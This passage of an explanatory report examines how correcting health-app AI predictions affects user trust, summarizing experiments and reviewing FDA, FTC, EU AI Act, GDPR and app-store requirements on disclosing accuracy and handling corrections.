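Corrections clearly made the app's estimates more accurate overall, but made its vegetable estimates slightly less accurate. The study measured accuracy, not trust. Ordinary users might also correct their meals less carefully than the staff did, or more accurately because they cooked the food themselves.

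Errors in food apps matter most to people with diabetes who use carbohydrate estimates to decide how much insulin to take. In *Carbohydrate Estimation by a Mobile Phone-Based System Versus Self-Estimations*, people with type 1 diabetes used a system called GoCARB. It recognized all three foods on the plate in 68 of 114 cases, and users had to correct the rest. For large meals, GoCARB's carbohydrate estimates were off by 16 grams on average, compared with 39 grams for people's own estimates, so relying on the system was usually the better choice. But the average error doesn't show whether users noticed when an estimate was still badly wrong after they had corrected the foods.

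We found no comparable studies of people correcting predictions about their sleep, activity, glucose or symptoms, although some may exist. Data from existing apps would be hard to interpret because users choose whether to correct a prediction, whereas the experiments with faces and textbooks required everyone in a group to give feedback. The users who correct the most probably get the worst predictions. If a company found that these users trusted its model less, it couldn't tell whether the corrections or the errors were responsible.

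### Which explanation fits the results?

Researchers have suggested several reasons why corrections might change trust. Each of them has to fit a rather mixed set of results.

| Experiment | Comparison | Trust after giving feedback | Estimated accuracy after giving feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2020 | People who only marked errors | Lower | Lower |
| Faces, 2026 | People who only marked errors | No significant difference | No significant difference |
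| Textbook passages (two experiments) | People who gave no feedback | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Sports emails, weaker model | People who gave no feedback | Higher | Lower after suggesting words |
| Sports emails, stronger model | People who gave no feedback and saw no explanation | Lower after suggesting words without an explanation | No significant difference |
| Diabetes model | The same people beforehand | No significant difference | Not reported |

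Honeycutt and colleagues think errors become more memorable when people have to fix them. A participant who agreed with the model could move on to the next photo, while one who disagreed had to spend time redrawing boxes. The second participant may therefore have remembered the errors better than the 80% of photos the model got right. This fits the 2020 result well, because everyone had to notice the errors but only some people had to fix them.

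This explanation fits the email experiment less well. People who suggested words to the weaker model also rated its accuracy lower, but they had to suggest words for every email, including those the model had labelled correctly, so their effort didn't single out the errors.

Making corrections may also annoy people, as Honeycutt and colleagues suggest. The food study by Liu and colleagues is consistent with this, since people preferred and trusted the method that took less effort. But healthcare workers who corrected the diabetes model by hand trusted it about as much as those who used automatic corrections, even though they clicked far more. Perhaps people mind the effort less when they can see that it is improving something.

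A related explanation is that people resent having their feedback ignored. This is well supported for human teams. Studies cited by Honeycutt and colleagues found that people trusted a leader more when the leader considered their input, and less when the leader asked for input and then disregarded it. Software users also get frustrated when they can't see what their feedback has changed, and the researchers warn in their 2026 paper that this can frustrate them more than never being able to give feedback.

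But ignored feedback can't easily explain the 2020 result. If it were the cause, people should have lost less trust when accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, because their corrections seemed to be working, but there was no sign of this. Telling people in the 2026 study that the model was learning should also have mattered, because only people who were told this could feel ignored when it didn't improve.

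The face experiments may have been too mild a test because every photo was new, so nobody corrected an error and then saw it again in the same photo. App users often see an error return after they correct it. Someone who has oat milk every morning may have to correct "whole milk" 30 times a month, and each repeat is clear evidence that the app hasn't used her correction. That gives her good reason to distrust its label for her milk, but not for her lunch. An app could avoid this without retraining any model by saving her correction and suggesting oat milk the next morning.

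To explain the differences between their experiments, Honeycutt and colleagues favour the idea that giving feedback on a matter of opinion feels like personalizing the model. Whether a box contains a face is a matter of fact, so correcting the box feels like fixing a faulty machine's mistakes. But people can reasonably disagree about which five words best identify a history text, so changing the list feels more like teaching the model to think as they do.

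This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers compared separate experiments and never varied how subjective the feedback was within one of them. The text model also displayed reasons for its guesses, which may have made people more forgiving, while the face model didn't. Every passage in the text experiments really was from one subject or the other, so some participants did correct plain errors, yet they trusted the model no less than people who gave no feedback. The email experiment is even harder to explain this way, since an email's correct label was a matter of fact, yet people who corrected the weaker model's labels trusted it more.

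Health predictions are also hard to sort into facts and opinions. A user's mood, for example, isn't an opinion in the way that a list of relevant words is. If she changes the app's prediction from "irritable" to "tired", she may feel that she is teaching the app about herself, or that it has made an obvious mistake. She may also wonder whether the app is right, as some users of period trackers do. Nobody seems to have tested which reaction is most common.

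### Finding out the right answer

Users may learn more about a model from seeing the right answers than from correcting it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, unrelated to health, in which people answered reasoning questions, discussed five of them with a partner, usually a chatbot, and then answered again. Some chatbots argued for the right answer in the early conversations and others for the wrong one.

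When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on a chatbot with a good record 67% of the time and on one with a bad record 21% of the time. When they didn't see the answers, a chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. They didn't learn that it was unreliable, even though they had talked to it repeatedly and could question its arguments.

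Even when shown the correct answers, people had trouble judging chatbots of middling quality. In the first experiment, which had 123 participants, a chatbot that had been right half the time wasn't significantly more persuasive than one that had always been wrong. Most health apps are also of middling quality, so their users would probably need more than five examples to judge them.

People may also go on relying on a model as before, even after they come to believe it is unreliable. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes this from two other ways in which feedback about a model's performance can fail. People may not change their opinion of the model at all, or they may change it too little. A questionnaire about trust could detect these two failures but would miss continued reliance.

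Period trackers could easily show users how far off each prediction was, because they store both the predicted date and the date the user logs. When a user logs a period, the app could display, "We predicted 12 June, and your period started on the 15th. Our last six predictions were off by four days on average." This would be useful even if the model never learned from the user's data. A heart-rhythm app could do something similar, but only if users reported their ECG results.

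Sleep trackers can't show users a correct reading to compare against, so people look for other ways to check them. In *Wearing Trust* (2026), older adults judged their wearables partly by whether the readings matched how their bodies felt. The researchers warn that this can reinforce an error as easily as correct it. Someone who wakes up tired will probably believe a low figure for deep sleep, but tiredness has many causes, so the match is only weak evidence that the figure is right.

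## What do regulators and app stores require?

A company's duty to disclose how accurate its predictions are depends mainly on whether its app counts as a medical device. If it does, the company usually has to test the app and describe the results to users, but it can often offer a similar prediction in a wellness app without publishing any accuracy figures. In either case, the company doesn't have to train its model on users' corrections.

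### The same estimate can be a device or a wellness feature

In the United States, software generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting how the body works. One app can therefore be a medical device while another that makes the same prediction is not. An app that estimates fertile days to help women follow their cycles can be a wellness product. Natural Cycles makes a similar estimate but sells it as contraception, so it needed FDA authorization, which it received in 2018.

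A company can't avoid the rules just by calling a feature "wellness". In 2025, WHOOP offered Blood Pressure Insights, a feature that gave wearers a daily estimate of their blood pressure. WHOOP told the FDA that the feature promoted a healthy lifestyle and wasn't a device. The agency rejected this argument in a warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), because it considered any blood pressure estimate "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. It also cited the feature's green, yellow and orange gauge and WHOOP's website, which advertised "medical-grade" insights.

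WHOOP's disclaimers didn't persuade the FDA, which had evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their high blood pressure anyway. The agency worried that a falsely low estimate might reassure someone with the condition. If a doctor then measured a high value, it might be mistaken for "white coat hypertension", a rise that occurs only at the clinic.

WHOOP refused to disable its blood pressure feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). In January 2026 the FDA revised its wellness guidance to allow some blood pressure estimates, and in June it closed the case with a short letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026). The letter cites both the new guidance and changes WHOOP had made to the feature and its labelling. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules for the feature "as modified". The letter doesn't describe the changes,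 so it is hard to tell how much each side conceded.

The dispute was about intended use, and neither letter settles how accurate the estimates are. SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* reports that WHOOP trained the model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and compared its estimates with clinical readings. The end of the case was not official approval of the feature's accuracy, though a wearer might reasonably take it that way.

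### What a wellness product may show

The FDA's *General Wellness* guidance (2026) covers low-risk products intended only for general wellness, such as managing sleep, stress or weight. The FDA doesn't intend to check whether these products follow device rules, including those on labelling and reporting harm.

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* shows that some of this freedom comes from Congress and some from the FDA. A 2016 law exempts software from the device rules if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with disease. If the software links a healthy lifestyle to a disease, for example by promoting exercise to reduce the risk of high blood pressure, the rules still apply but the FDA chooses not to enforce them. The agency can reverse that choice by revising its guidance again.

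For wearables that estimate things like blood pressure or blood oxygen, the guidance draws the line mostly by what the product tells the user.

| A wellness product may | It loses that status if it |
|---|---|
| Show values, ranges and trends | Refers to a specific disease or diagnostic threshold |
| Relate them to sleep, stress or recovery | Gives treatment guidance or prompts a specific clinical action |
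| Suggest that seeing a professional may be helpful | Calls the value abnormal, or sends ongoing alerts to manage a disease |
| Show values like those used in clinics, if the company has validated them | Claims clinical accuracy or "medical grade" quality |

These limits make it harder for wearers to misuse a wellness feature as a diagnosis, but they also discourage some useful disclosures. A wellness band can show a blood pressure value and suggest seeing a professional, but it can't tell the wearer that the value is above the threshold for hypertension. The company must validate the value, but the guidance doesn't require it to publish the results. It is also unclear from the guidance whether plainly stating the average error, compared with a cuff, would count as a claim of clinical accuracy, so a cautious lawyer might advise leaving the error out.

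The FDA recognizes that wellness products can be wrong. For example, it lists inaccuracy as a risk of software that records workouts, but still considers the software low-risk because the software makes no claim about disease. The FDA also warns that a product covered by its guidance has not necessarily been shown to be safe or effective.

Whether a feature is regulated as a medical device can affect how much the public learns about its accuracy. Apple's high blood pressure alert needed FDA clearance because it names a disease, even though it gives no blood pressure reading. Its sensitivity and specificity are public. WHOOP's feature gives a reading but counts as a wellness product, so the FDA doesn't require WHOOP to publish comparable figures.

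### Predictions that remain devices

Skin apps and heart-rhythm alerts are much harder to present as wellness products. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that analyses a picture of a skin lesion to tell whether the lesion is malignant is a device. Even an ordinary photo counts as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose. Software that detects atrial fibrillation from an ECG is also a device.

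Cautious wording doesn't necessarily keep software from being regulated as a medical device. For example, the FDA considers software to be a device if it analyses the intervals between heartbeats to diagnose atrial fibrillation. It also considers software to be a device if it uses the same intervals to identify only "a possible heart rhythm irregularity" and recommend follow-up tests.

An app can be on sale without having been reviewed, even if regulators classify apps of its kind as medical devices. The FDA had approved none of the AI skin apps in the 2023 audit described earlier.

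The FDA has set conditions for rhythm alerts that use an optical pulse signal since it authorized Apple's in 2018. The labelling must summarize the clinical tests, describe what the software measures and identify situations where it may work less well. The company must also test whether users can interpret the output correctly and know when to seek care. This is one of the few requirements anywhere that companies check whether users understand a disclosure, although users can understand an alert without knowing how likely it is to be wrong.

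Software for health professionals can avoid being classed as a medical device if it lets them review the basis for its recommendations. In one of the FDA's examples, exempt software uses a lung patient's age and daily steps to suggest follow-up options. It identifies these inputs, describes the algorithm in plain language and flags problems such as days with missing step counts. In another example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram is still a device because it doesn't disclose enough about its inputs, its test data or the factors behind each recommendation.

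A consumer app can't use this exemption, however well it explains its predictions, because its users aren't health professionals. That makes some sense, since doctors can better judge the explanation. But it also means the exemption only gives companies a reason to explain predictions to doctors, not to the public. Other FDA policies can still spare some patient-facing software from enforcement.

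### Voluntary principles on transparency

The FDA, Health Canada and the United Kingdom's medicines regulator published joint transparency principles in June 2024, as Tazbaz (2024), in *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, announced. The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* covers all four kinds of disclosure introduced at the start. Among other things, the regulators recommend disclosing:

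- known biases and ways in which the model fails;
- confidence intervals for its outputs;
- groups of patients that the training or test data represent poorly;
- updates to the device, with timely notice to users.

The principles also recommend putting information where people need it, for example as a warning on the screen at a risky step. The evidence on labels supports this more than it supports adding another page to the terms of use. However, the principles are voluntary even for the medical devices they were written for, and a sleep tracker sold as a wellness product falls outside them. They mention transparent reporting of failures but don't recommend that companies let users correct a prediction or report it as wrong.

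The FDA has also drafted more detailed advice for companies that submit AI devices for review. The draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes an example of a "model card", a short standard summary of a model, which could make apps easier to compare. The final version is on the FDA's "B-list" of planned guidance, which the agency works on as resources allow.

### Getting model changes approved in advance

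A device company that retrains its model may need to make a new submission to the FDA before releasing the new version. With a predetermined change control plan, which the agency reviews together with the original product, the company can make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and what effect they may have.

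Suppose the maker of a rhythm alert wants to retrain its model every year on alerts that users have since checked with an ECG. Its plan could allow a new version only if, on a fixed set of test recordings, it catches at least as many real cases as the old one with no more false alerts, and could require separate results for each age group. The company could release a version that passed straight to users, but would need a new submission to make the same software predict strokes.

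Such a plan would let a company learn from customers' corrections after checking them, as suggested earlier, but would not require the company to use them.

Plans can also cover models that change differently for different users. Healthcare Dive reports that, under the December 2024 version of the guidance, companies should specify whether updates will be automatic and whether they will vary between clinics or patients. The labelling should disclose that the device uses machine learning, that it has an authorized plan and that its performance may change. The guidance isn't binding, but the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that plans include performance requirements and labelling or notification requirements for changes.

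A wellness company faces no such review. It can replace its sleep algorithm overnight, and U.S. device rules don't require it to tell anyone.

### Chatbots don't fit the categories well

A health chatbot can give wellness advice in one reply and suggest a diagnosis in the next. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says that it is neither guidance nor a change in policy.

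Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA proposes to assess risk on two scales: how strongly the software directs the user's actions (or whether it acts on its own) and how much harm a wrong output could do. For example, Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) contrasts a score for the risk of future heart trouble with an instruction to go to an emergency department. The agency is also considering whether software for patients carries more risk than software for professionals.

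Two of the FDA's questions relate closely to appropriate trust. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the agency singles out functions whose users may be unable to judge whether an output is correct. It is also considering the two ways a chatbot can misjudge urgency. Telling too few people to seek care can delay treatment, while telling too many can cause anxiety and reduce trust in the advice over time.

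The most important question for consumer chatbots is which functions are devices, and Covington points out that the paper doesn't settle it. Companies have meanwhile made their own judgements. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 to give wellness recommendations, and that Dexcom said this needed no submission to the FDA.

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and companies sent hundreds of comments. Formal rules could still take years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and Covington notes that key guidance followed several years later.

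### False claims and state laws

Wellness apps are still subject to the law on deceptive advertising, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. In 2015 the FTC acted against the sellers of MelApp and Mole Detective, alleging that they lacked adequate evidence for their claims that the apps could assess melanoma risk from photos. In 2016 it brought a case over Instant Blood Pressure, a phone app whose maker had advertised it as being as accurate as a blood pressure cuff.

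In these cases, companies are punished for what they claim. A company that makes no claim about accuracy faces much less legal risk, so this part of the law can encourage silence as well as honesty. A company can safely publish a specific figure such as "wrong by four days on average" if it is true and the company can prove it, but it costs less to publish nothing.

Some states require disclosure of AI in health care, but mostly just the fact that it is being used. None of the three laws described here requires disclosure of an error rate. A California law that took effect in 2025 covers clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters. Unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message, it must include a disclosure that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a person. Another California law, in effect since January 2026, bars AI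 systems from implying that they are licensed health professionals. Utah passed a law in 2025 that requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they aren't human.

That may limit what they achieve, because the mere mention of AI can raise expectations, as it did in the fertility-app experiment described earlier.

### Duties to inform users in the European Union

The European Union makes a similar distinction between wellness and medicine. *Health, Wellbeing, and Consumer Protection in the Era of AI*, by the campaign group Health Action International, notes that some health apps are medical devices, while wellness apps often fall under general consumer law instead. The group considers this protection too weak, arguing that people with diabetes may rely on glucose apps whose small print rules out medical use.

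If an app is a medical device, EU rules require the maker to explain its intended purpose, its performance, and its remaining risks and limits. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. Article 13 requires instructions for use that cover the system's accuracy, its performance for specific groups, its data, any planned changes, and its ability to explain its results.

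As of December 2026, these high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The original act set them to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as August 2028. The part of the act that matters most for health chatbots now is the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Its start date was August 2026.

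Even when the high-risk duties begin, they may not help people who use an app at home. The instructions are for "deployers", and the act's definition leaves out anyone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A hospital that buys a skin-cancer model is a deployer, but someone who photographs a mole at home would have to rely mainly on the device rules.

### A test of the EU's instructions for use

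*Transparency in healthcare AI* (Spagnolli, Tolomini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could find what they wanted to know in the instructions that Article 13 requires. The survey covered 812 adults in the European Economic Area: 238 managers, 115 health professionals, 229 patients with a chronic condition and 230 IT workers.

The researchers simplified the required content into a list of 12 section titles, such as "Performance with specific (groups of) persons". They also took 24 questions from earlier research on what patients and professionals want to know about medical AI. Each participant saw two questions, rated how relevant each one was and chose the section most likely to answer it.

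Participants did better than chance on every question, but they often disagreed. For 14 of the 24 questions, fewer than half chose the same section. The table shows the questions closest to the disclosures discussed here and patients' average relevance rating for each, out of 5.

| Question | Share who chose the most popular section | Relevance to patients |
|---|---|---|
| Is a person overseeing the device? | 71% | 4.06 |
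| Does it explain its results simply? | 63% | 4.36 |
| Which types of patient are underrepresented? | 57% | 4.40 |
| Has anyone tested that it works as expected? | 47% | 4.47 |
| For which patients is it not recommended? | 44% | 4.20 |
| What does it consider about each medical situation? | 19% | 4.00 |

Patients rated data protection (4.58) as most relevant, followed by whether anyone had tested the device. Yet fewer than half of all participants agreed on where to look for the test results. Participants were also less confident in their choices when they disagreed more, so it seems many of them noticed they were guessing.

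Health professionals ranked the question about testing 15th of 24, while patients ranked it second. This comparison is weak because each question went to only about 19 patients and 10 health professionals. The patients' average age was 26, so they may not represent most people with chronic illness.

Spagnolli and colleagues recommend keeping the required content but adding navigation that starts from users' questions. That seems sensible, but they didn't test it. Participants saw only section titles, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone would understand the answers. None of the 24 questions was about how to correct or report a wrong prediction, so the study can't show how much people want that information.

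### Can people demand an explanation or a correction?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to wellness apps as well as devices. It lets people request a copy of their personal data, which can include predictions an app has stored about them. A user of a period tracker could therefore request its stored mood predictions as well as the moods she logged.

The right to an explanation is narrower. A company must provide meaningful information about the logic involved when it makes a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain, in an understandable way, how it actually used the person's data, and that handing over a formula isn't enough. But a predicted period date or a sleep score probably doesn't count as such a decision. The AI Act's separate right to an explanation covers a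 list of uses such as credit scoring and hiring, but not these predictions.

People can also have inaccurate personal data corrected, such as a wrong period date or a medicine they no longer take. This right is harder to apply to predictions. European data-protection authorities advised in their guidelines on profiling that it extends to inferred data, but they gave an example of its limits. If a medical practice's software places a man in a group likely to develop heart disease and he never develops it, the prediction wasn't necessarily inaccurate, because it only stated a probability. He may still add a statement, for example that a more thorough examination found his risk to be lower.

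By the same reasoning, someone can't have a prediction of a 70% chance of eczema erased as "wrong" just because the rash turns out to be something else. But if an app stores a mood prediction as a fact, recording that a woman was irritable on Tuesday, and she says she wasn't, she has a strong case for correction because only she can know. Correcting her record wouldn't by itself require the company to retrain its model.

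U.S. rights vary by state. Washington's 2023 health-data law also covers inferred health data, and it gives people the right to see and delete their data but not to correct it.

### What Apple and Google require

App stores can set rules for wellness apps that device regulators don't oversee, because companies need the stores to reach most phone users. Apple's 2025 review guidelines require health apps to disclose the data and methods behind any claim about a measurement's accuracy. Apple may reject apps whose claims it can't validate. It also bans apps that claim to measure blood pressure or blood glucose with only the phone's sensors, and tells developers to remind users to consult a doctor before making medical decisions.

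As written, Apple's rule requires more of a wellness app than the FDA does. But the rule applies to accuracy claims about measurements, so an app can avoid it by making no such claims. The audits of skin apps also suggest that store review approves many poorly documented apps.

In its 2025 policies, Google Play prohibited misleading health features and asked developers of unregulated medical apps to state in the store description that their apps aren't medical devices. This notice can correct a misunderstanding about an app's legal status, but it gives no information about the app's accuracy.

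Google also requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive content without leaving the app. This rule doesn't clearly cover dangerous errors, such as an unsafe dose in a chatbot's polite answer.

### What is compulsory for three kinds of app

The table assumes the period tracker is a wellness product, the rhythm alert is an authorized medical device and the chatbot isn't classed as a device. "Voluntary" means none of the rules above requires it, though anything a company claims must be truthful.

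| Disclosure or correction | Period tracker | Rhythm alert | Health chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing the use of AI | Voluntary | Recommended by the FDA | Compulsory in the EU unless obvious, and for some chatbots in some U.S. states |
| Accuracy | Voluntary | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Situations where it works badly | Voluntary | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Reasons for a particular prediction | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
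| Notice that the model has changed | Voluntary | Compulsory in the U.S. if the approved change plan requires it | Voluntary |
| Correcting wrong personal data | Compulsory on request in the EU; varies by U.S. state | Same | Same |
| Correcting a stored prediction | Possible in the EU if it is inaccurate; otherwise users may add a statement | Same | Same |
| A button for reporting wrong predictions | Voluntary | Voluntary, though the company must report serious harm to regulators | Voluntary, though Google Play requires one for offensive content |
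| Training the shared model on corrections | Voluntary | Voluntary, and may need FDA review | Voluntary |
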